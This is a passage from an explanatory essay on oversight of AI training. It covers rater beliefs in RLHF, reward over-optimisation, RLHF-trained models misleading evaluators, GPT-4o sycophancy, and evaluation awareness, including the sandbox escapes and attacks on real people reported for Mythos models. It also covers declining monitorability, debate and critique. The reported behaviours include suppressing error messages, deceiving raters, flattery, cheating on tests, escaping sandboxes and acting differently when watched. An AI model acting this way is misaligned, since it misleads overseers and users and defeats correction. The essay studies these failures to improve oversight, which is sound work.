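Lang and colleagues test this on a companion example, in which an assistant installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the rater can't distinguish it from no attempt. Standard RLHF favours not trying to install NumPy when the rater assumes success 90% of the time, and a long, detailed log that the rater doesn't want to read when the rater assumes it 10% of the time. With the rater's beliefs built into the fitting, the system learns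 the best policy in both cases, which is to install NumPy with the default log.

Suppose other comparisons have fixed the value of stopping at 1. If a rater who assumes success 90% of the time values a quiet log at 5.5, then a silent success must be worth 6, because 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. If developers wrongly thought that the rater assumed success 80% of the time, they would calculate a value of about 6.6. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values, provided that the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity.

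The CUDA example does leave an ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages beforehand. If the rater thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely, adding 10 to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other changes none of the rater's choices. The system may therefore learn values that reward suppressing errors. With a 50% success rate, the system hid errors even when the fitting used the rater's true beliefs. With a 10% success rate, it learned not to, but Lang and colleagues attribute that to luck, since the rater's choices did not determine which values it would learn.

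*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the approach to raters who see everything but don't understand all of it. Its *belief model* lists the features the rater cares about and records how strongly each is present in each run and how strongly the rater believes it is present in each observation. The model may also include prior knowledge about which values are possible. The rater's score is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by that feature's value to the rater. The true value is the same sum with the actual strengths.

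In one of their examples, a child, Alice, gives scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 to four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Since the stories contain these features in different known combinations, the scores give four equations with four unknowns. Solving them shows that she values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. Anyone who knows the features of a new story can then predict how much she will like it.

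In a second example, a rater judging computer code misses a security vulnerability. If the rater doesn't recognise a vulnerability in any of the samples, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a fitted reward could even favour them. But suppose the rater scores a working program with no visible flaw at 1 and one with a noticed vulnerability at −9. A vulnerability must then be worth −10, and developers who know that the first program also contains one can correct its score from 1 to −9.

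The ambiguity disappears when any change in the rater's values that leaves all the scores unchanged also leaves the true value of every run unchanged. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. If nothing restricts the possible values in advance, completeness means the real features of every run are some linear combination of the features the rater perceives in the observations. This is the same as the rank condition for recovering a target quantity when the whole state is unobservable, with the rater's perceptions as the sensor rows and the true features as the target. Raters don't have to judge every case correctly, but they must recognise each kind of problem in at least some cases, because a kind of flaw that no rater ever recognises remains unobservable.

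### The trouble with obtaining a belief model

Developers can't infer both a rater's beliefs and values from the rater's choices alone. The earlier rater who scored a clean log at 0.6 believed 80% of clean logs were accurate and valued a hidden failure at −1. A rater who believed 90% were accurate and valued a hidden failure at −3 would give the same score. Developers need separate information about beliefs, which they could get, for example, by asking raters what they think happened.

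Beliefs also differ between people, and nobody forms a probability for every possible state of a complicated computer system. Modelling beliefs about a few relevant features is more realistic, but somebody must choose the features. A trivial belief model with a single feature called "goodness" is always available, but it is useless because filling it in would require already knowing the true values. The approach only helps if the belief model is easier to find than the values. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that handwritten belief models do not transfer to the open-ended tasks that language-model agents perform.

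Lang and Forré relax the requirement somewhat by accepting any complete model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a very capable AI model. To imitate the rater's beliefs, developers might prompt that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments. A model may predict what people would say without its internal features matching what people would believe. The correction for the code example also requires an AI model that reliably detects the vulnerability the rater missed and represents it in a form the fitted values can use.

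*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that raters' beliefs matter, though it studies a different kind of belief, namely what raters assume about an agent's abilities. A short route along a cliff is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that sometimes swerves, so a rater comparing two clips has to guess how well the trained car will drive.

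In the study, some participants first watched a simulated car driving well, others watched it crash, and a third group watched neither. All then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pair containing one faster clip and one more cautious clip. The analysis included 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third. The comparison used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The result supports the claim that beliefs affect choices, but is weak evidence of how large the effect is in commercial rating work.

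Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting raters' beliefs instead of modelling them, by telling raters about the agent's limitations and showing them samples of its current behaviour. The samples have to be representative, since a flattering selection would manipulate the ratings. In a simulated grid world with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time earned an average return of −7.4 when the rater assumed the correct rate of random moves, and −8.5 when the rater assumed perfect control. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it averaged 3.1 if the rater assumed perfect control and only 1.5 if the rater's belief was accurate.

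### Adding a second source of evidence

Li and colleagues train a language model to monitor the agent, without using belief models. The monitor reads the agent's complete record and writes a criticism of any deception in it, which a separate verifier checks against the record. The monitor receives c points for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for a false accusation, a missed deception or a flawed criticism. The agent loses reward when the verifier confirms that it deceived.

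They prove that honest behaviour and accurate monitoring are the only stable outcome if some truly optimal policy is honest, the expected penalties outweigh what the agent gains from misleading the rater, and the verifier's average score is always off by less than c/2. On an honest record, a correct report should score 0 and a false accusation −c. Errors smaller than c/2 can't reverse that order, so the monitor still does better by being accurate.

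In experiments with small open models of 4 to 8 billion weights, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26% at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and by 39.8% at completing shopping tasks without deception. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. Like other ways of giving raters AI help, the method replaces the rater's limited view with a wider one. But the verifier still has to recognise deception from the record, so the method can't correct errors that leave no trace there or that the verifier would also misjudge.

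### Learning when rewards are sometimes missing

A separate line of research studies learning systems that observe their true reward only some of the time. In the basic set-up, described in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), the system gets either a reward reading or an explicit signal that the reward is unobserved at each step. Whether it gets a reading depends on a *monitor*, which can have its own state and respond to the system's actions. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives examples of what a reading can depend on, such as pressing a button, carrying a special item or entering an area with measuring instruments.

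*Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses a small world with two coins, one worth more than the other. The system can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, and monitoring carries a penalty. A common exploration strategy is to assume that anything unfamiliar is as good as it could be. A system that does this values both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one and never learns that the other is worth more. To learn the best policy, it must first press the button, which earns nothing in itself. Developers overseeing AI training may likewise have to pay for measurements that don't improve the current model.

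Once some true rewards are available, the system can fit a reward model to them and use it to estimate the rest. Developers could do something similar in the CUDA example by rerunning a random sample of installations to check what happened. Suppose they mix the audited scores with ordinary ratings. At 50% success, a hidden failure scores −2 without an audit and −5 with one, while a logged failure scores −4. Hiding failures would still score better on average until developers audited more than two-thirds of the quiet logs. They would do better to fit the reward model only to the audited cases, provided its input includes the assistant's commands. Even a fairly small random sample would then show that hidden failures are worse than logged ones.

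This works because the audit reveals the truth and the developers know which cases they audited. Ordinary human ratings don't show when the true reward is missing, since a rater who misses a vulnerability gives the program a score like any other. Sometimes the only possible audit is to wait for the consequences, which may take too long, and some errors can't be audited at all. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem "hopeless" when, for example, the rewards are never observable. In these cases, a reward model can't supply the missing rewards by itself because it has no true rewards to learn from.

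## What happens when training optimises a flawed measurement

A reward model can predict human judgements accurately when training begins and become inaccurate later, because training changes the answers it has to score. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. Reinforcement learning then makes long answers more likely, until the language model writes 2,000 words when 200 would be enough. The reward model still gives these answers high scores, although people would now prefer shorter ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention encountering overly long answers of this kind in other experiments at OpenAI (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022).

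The faulty thermometer in the heated room always read 2 degrees high, whatever the controller did, so the harm was limited. Training on a flawed score is more like using a heater that can warm the thermometer directly. The reading can keep rising long after the room has stopped getting warmer. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law here, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

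A milder problem arises even if the score is right on average. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only about 1 point better, because half of its lead is noise. Picking high-scoring answers still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise cannot make true quality fall as the score rises. They did observe such a fall, and they attribute it mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

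### Over-optimisation in numbers

Collecting enough human judgements to measure the fall in true quality would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion weights, to most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against each small model. Throughout, they could compare the small model's score with the gold score.

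The researchers optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model's weights. The model writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising.

For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score fitted the formula d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. The values of α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 point when d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of 0.75 points. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and confirmed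 it with values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fitted better.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also estimated that splitting the same training into k rounds, and collecting fresh comparisons in each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. This estimate relies on some simplifying assumptions that they did not test. In control terms, recalibrating the sensor during training should allow more optimisation before the score becomes misleading.

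Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

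Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a decline. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which roughly doubles the safe amount of optimisation but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

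These results are encouraging for one kind of flaw, because developers can predict over-optimisation and postpone it by buying more data. But in both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the gold model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the simulated rater was right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real raters may choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

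### Faults that become harder to see

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a software executive who is worried about bugs and pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. In the short run the developers may fix some bugs. But a program that fails silently earns them the same bonus, so over time they stop reporting failures. Customers still experience the failures, but the executive no longer learns of them.

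Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same structure. Raters mark down the faults they notice, so training favours faults that people systematically overlook. This happens even if the model is too weak to plan deception. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it damages the process of noticing and fixing problems, on which most engineering depends. "Uniquely" seems too strong, since training on any imperfect score favours the errors that the score misses.

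It also matters whether the remaining faults are less visible because training removed the noticeable ones or because it disguised them. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which raters would notice 80. If training removes 70 of those 80, 30 faults remain and raters miss 20 of them. The hidden share has risen from 20% to 67%, but the model has improved and has no more hidden faults than before. Now suppose training removes only 40 of the noticeable faults and disguises another 30. Then 60 faults remain and raters miss 50 of them. Raters would see 10 faults in either model.

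Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF disguises faults. They trained models of about 7 billion weights on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers paid 35 people with reading or teaching experience to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

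The answers were barely more correct after RLHF, but people approved them more often.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
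| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows visible faults becoming hidden. In one case the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

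This is good evidence for Wentworth's claim when tasks are hard and judges are hurried. The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they could report only whether an answer was correct. The models were also small by current standards. People with more time or better help might have done much better.

Models in 2026 still exploit flaws in scoring, but at very different rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan for how often models pursue a high score without doing the task, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That spread suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating that a test detects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted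 it, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

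The company's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared the weakness of the new training reward, because a user who enjoys flattery will approve of it in both the trial and training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

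The roll-out began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Feedback after release exposed the problem quickly, but this was an error that many people could recognise once they saw enough of it. People might have taken far longer to notice a mistake in medical advice that sounded equally pleasant.

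### Fifty rounds of imperfect checking

Developers repeat the cycle of training, testing and repair many times, so a small share of missed faults in each round can add up. Suppose that in each round 10% of sound models develop a fault, and overseers catch and repair 90% of these faults while the rest stay hidden permanently. Each round then leaves 1% of the sound models with a hidden fault. After 50 rounds, about 61% of the models (0.99⁵⁰) are still sound and about 39% have a hidden fault. If the overseers catch 99% of faults, only about 5% of the models have a hidden fault after 50 rounds.

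To the overseers, things would appear to be improving. They find faults in 9% of models in the first round but in only about 5.5% in the fiftieth, because fewer sound models are left to develop new ones. (This supposes that a model with a hidden fault doesn't develop a visible one as well.)

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that AI development may drift towards misalignment that developers do not detect. The example shows how this could happen without any model planning it, since testing removes visible faults while hidden ones accumulate. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends mainly on the assumption that hidden faults are never removed. If later training or a new test removed 10% of them each round, the hidden share would level off at about 9%.

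The example also assumes that every repair is real. If one repair in ten only hid the fault, as Wentworth fears, the hidden share would reach about 62% after 50 rounds. And it assumes that each round starts from the previous round's model. Developers who pretrain a new model from scratch leave behind the faults in the old weights, but not those that come from data or methods they reuse.

The catch rate may also fall over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little direction, makes people worse at supervising them. Users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. If overseers in the example caught only 80% of faults, the hidden share after 50 rounds would be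 about 64%.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use these approvals as a training signal. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads fluently, and training would then favour confident, skimmable summaries, which discourage careful review even more. They cite evidence for several steps in this loop, but they present the whole loop as a possibility and have not demonstrated it.

One of their remedies is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers find them. This would measure the catch rate that the example assumed. If reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 82% and 95%. However, the estimate covers only errors like the planted ones, which can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

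### Lower error rates from more suspicious models

In sandbox tests of Anthropic's Claude models, the measured error fell while the measurement became less trustworthy. Help Net Security reports that the escape rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which was more suspicious that it was being tested. A rough calculation shows how much test recognition would be needed to explain that fall.

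If Mythos 5.2 always behaved well when it recognised a test, and otherwise misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios to bring the misbehaviour rate down from 39% to 3.1%. If it recognised only half of them, it would be misbehaving in 6.2% of the rest, which would still be a large improvement. So evaluation awareness could account for the whole fall only if the model recognised nearly all the tests and nearly always behaved well when it did.

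In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses results Anthropic published from a separate set of automated audits, in which investigators also examined the model's internal computations. The investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way this awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to correct the 3.1%.

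In July 2026, during an AISI test of its hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they examined. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of the evaluation.

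A model's belief that it is in a test doesn't make bad behaviour harmless. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence of alignment.

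Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well models respect warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

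The models' success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and there were only six models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models which scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test therefore estimated the failure rate poorly but still helped to rank the models.

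Other sources of evidence are getting weaker too. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. In the paper behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on AISI's pre-release tests of new models and found that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected. In AISI's work on cheating, models often cheated without reasoning about it in their written text, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

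### Measures kept out of training

Developers can respond by keeping some measures out of the training score. Training then doesn't directly reward behaviour that exploits flaws in those measures, so they are more likely to stay informative. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score showed the decline because the optimisation never used it. Before the GPT-4o launch, the expert testers' impressions were the only measure that suggested a problem. Mitchell and colleagues likewise accept training on people's approvals only if developers audit those approvals against independent measures of how well people are supervising.

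Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that a measure kept separate from training can still miss the same errors as the training score. Their evaluators took no part in the training, and the programmers among them wrote their own tests, which the model had never encountered. The wrong outputs still misled them, because they overlooked the same errors that the reward failed to penalise. An independent measure has to miss different errors from the training score. A second group of hurried readers would not meet that condition, whereas a full set of tests for each program would come much closer.

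Developers also optimise against a held-out measure to some extent whenever they act on it. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. Suppose that developers try ten training runs and keep the one with the best held-out score, and that real differences between the runs vary as much as the noise in the score. If real differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score about 2.2 points above average but be only about 1.1 points better, which is still a useful gain. Choosing the best of ten is also mild optimisation by the measure that Gao and colleagues used, with a KL divergence of 1.4, compared with 9 for the best of 22,000. A held-out measure should therefore become less reliable slowly if developers consult it rarely, and faster if they repeatedly adjust the training until the score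 looks good.

Keeping a test out of training does not prevent a model from recognising it as a test. OpenAI notes that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, so developers have to keep making them more realistic. Holding a test out removes one reason for its results to mislead, but a model may have learned from other tests how to behave when it suspects it is being tested.

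When a held-out measure reveals a fault, the quickest remedy is to add that measure to the training score, but then it is no longer held out. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely ways for AI development to fail is that an organisation sees a problem and trains until it can no longer see it. The alternative is to find and change what caused the fault. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could go back to an earlier model because that model didn't have the fault.

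## Scalable oversight: helping people see errors they would miss

People reading in a hurry often miss the same errors that the training score fails to detect. Scalable oversight tries to improve the judging, usually by having AI systems help a person evaluate another AI system's work. In control terms, developers are trying to repair the sensor so that feedback can work again.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a central part of this problem *informed oversight*. Suppose an overseer asks an AI system for an original painting, and the system closely copies an obscure one. Nothing on the canvas reveals the copying, so even a careful overseer may give it full marks. The evidence is in how the system produced the painting. To score the painting correctly, the overseer needs any information the system has that is relevant to the painting's quality.

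Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this more exactly. An overseer gives an agent the score B(y) for an action y whose true value is U(y). From the agent's perspective, maximising the score is equivalent to maximising the true value if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent. Roughly, this means that the agent can't predict how the score will differ from the true value. Scores that are often 3 points too high or too low do little harm if the agent can't predict which. But if copies reliably score 3 points too high, training will favour a copy over any original that is less than 3 points better. Arbital notes that the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

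### Assistants that help with evaluation

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which builds up the overseer's abilities in stages. A person first trains agents on tasks simple enough to judge unaided. Those agents then help the person judge a more capable agent. A reward model learns from the assisted judgements, and the new agent can help evaluate the next one. For example, someone who can't check a 200-page engineering report could train one assistant to redo the calculations and another to compare each quotation with its source. With their findings, the person could tell apart two reports that had looked equally good.

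The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues accept that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer is as hard as finding it. They expect the assumption to hold if the user also asks for an explanation. But explanations can also mislead. The models that Wen and colleagues trained argued for their answers, and people approved their wrong answers more often after RLHF.

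*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. Language models played four games in which one side tried to defeat the other's oversight. The overseer judged a debate, looked for a hidden flaw in a program, tried to identify the secret enemy in the party game Mafia, or tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping a company's control. The researchers rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, the system used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger model would win about 10 out of 11 direct comparisons, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for flawed programs and 9.4% in the escape game. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

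These games are much simpler than real oversight, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The more useful result is that outcomes depend heavily on the task. In debate, judges performed better as general ability increased, while debaters' success stayed roughly flat.

Engels and colleagues also modelled chains of oversight, in which each model, once overseen, oversees a stronger one. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. If the system is 400 points more capable than the overseer, the two sides are evenly matched and oversight succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With two, all three steps succeed only about 56% of the time, because the added chance of failure from a third step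 outweighs the benefit of making each step easier.

### Criticism from a second model

A simpler form of help is to have an AI model write a critique of the work. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a security flaw, and a critic correctly describes the flaw in 16 of them but invents one in 20 of the sound programs. If the reviewer believes every critique, they will reject 16 flawed programs and 20 sound ones. The critic therefore has to find real flaws, and the reviewer has to be able to tell which of the reported flaws are real.

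*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises work from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

In one set of experiments, a stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In the baseline, which researchers call *consultancy*, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

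The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Where the critic failed to help, judges did much less checking when they had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Using one would also take few resources, since a single critique provided nearly all the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

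### Finding one false entry among 1,024

Critiques can be wrong in ways that a person can't judge, and so can replies to them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called *debate*, in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate.

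Suppose debater A says that a company's 1,024 payments came to £501,000. The true total is £500,000, but A counted payment 700 as £1,500 instead of £500. Debater B knows this, but the judge has no time to add up all the payments.

The judge asks A for the total of the first 512 payments. A gives the correct figure, so the extra £1,000 must be in the second half, and B challenges that half. A then gives a total for the first 768 payments that is £1,000 too high, so B challenges payments 513 to 768. Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds only payment 700 is left. The judge looks at the invoice, sees £500 and rules for B. A could have moved the false amount by misstating a different subtotal, but could not have removed it while defending a false total. The judge has to check that the subtotals add up and then read one invoice.

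Irving and colleagues describe this halving method for counting prime numbers and checking long simulations. They also prove that, in an idealised case where the debaters play perfectly, a judge that is a fast algorithm can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a finished answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, which computer scientists believe is much smaller. In a small experiment, a program identified handwritten digits from only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing debaters chose the pixels.

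Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. The judge must also be able to settle the last disputed question. In the example, that requires a genuine invoice. If an AI assistant has suppressed an error message and no other record exists, two debaters can only contradict each other about whether the installation failed.

Much of the theory since then is about how little the judge needs to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect, and finds that very few are enough even for complex problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that debaters can query, and looks for protocols that consult it rarely. Such results count how often a debate needs the judge, but take the judge's answers as given.

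*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for people making mistakes when they check a claim. Its guarantees depend on how often the check itself passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If these errors together let through 15% of false claims in each round, and the rounds fail independently, about 0.3% survive three rounds. The rounds may not be independent, however, because a person who misunderstands the subject may make the same mistake in all three.

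### Flaws that neither debater can locate

In the payments example, debater B knew which entry was false. A dishonest debater can sometimes prevent this by breaking an easy question into sub-questions that are too hard for either side to answer. Both may know the argument contains a mistake, but B loses because B can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and early debate experiments produced it unintentionally.

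*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave protocols in which the honest side can win with limited computation. They require the debater to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the advantage of focusing on one disputed step.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change what the second debater has to do. The first debater, the *prover*, divides its claim into sub-claims. The second, the *estimator*, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover has written code with a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give low probabilities throughout.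 The estimator wins without locating the flaw, because the prover can't reliably show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover to do this.

But the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 independent sub-claims to be true. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is about 82% likely, but if each is 95% likely, it is only about 36% likely. Small disagreements about the sub-claims can therefore change whether the conclusion is likely. An argument that needed only 10 of the 20 would hardly be affected. The protocol accepts a correct claim only if the prover can find a *stable* argument for it, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. When no such argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim, so overseers get a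 false alarm instead of a missed error. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### People as judges

Experiments up to 2024 found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, at least when the debaters could read a text the judges couldn't see. In many of these studies, however, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline. When judges could see all the evidence, they didn't consistently do better with debate than on their own.

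Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

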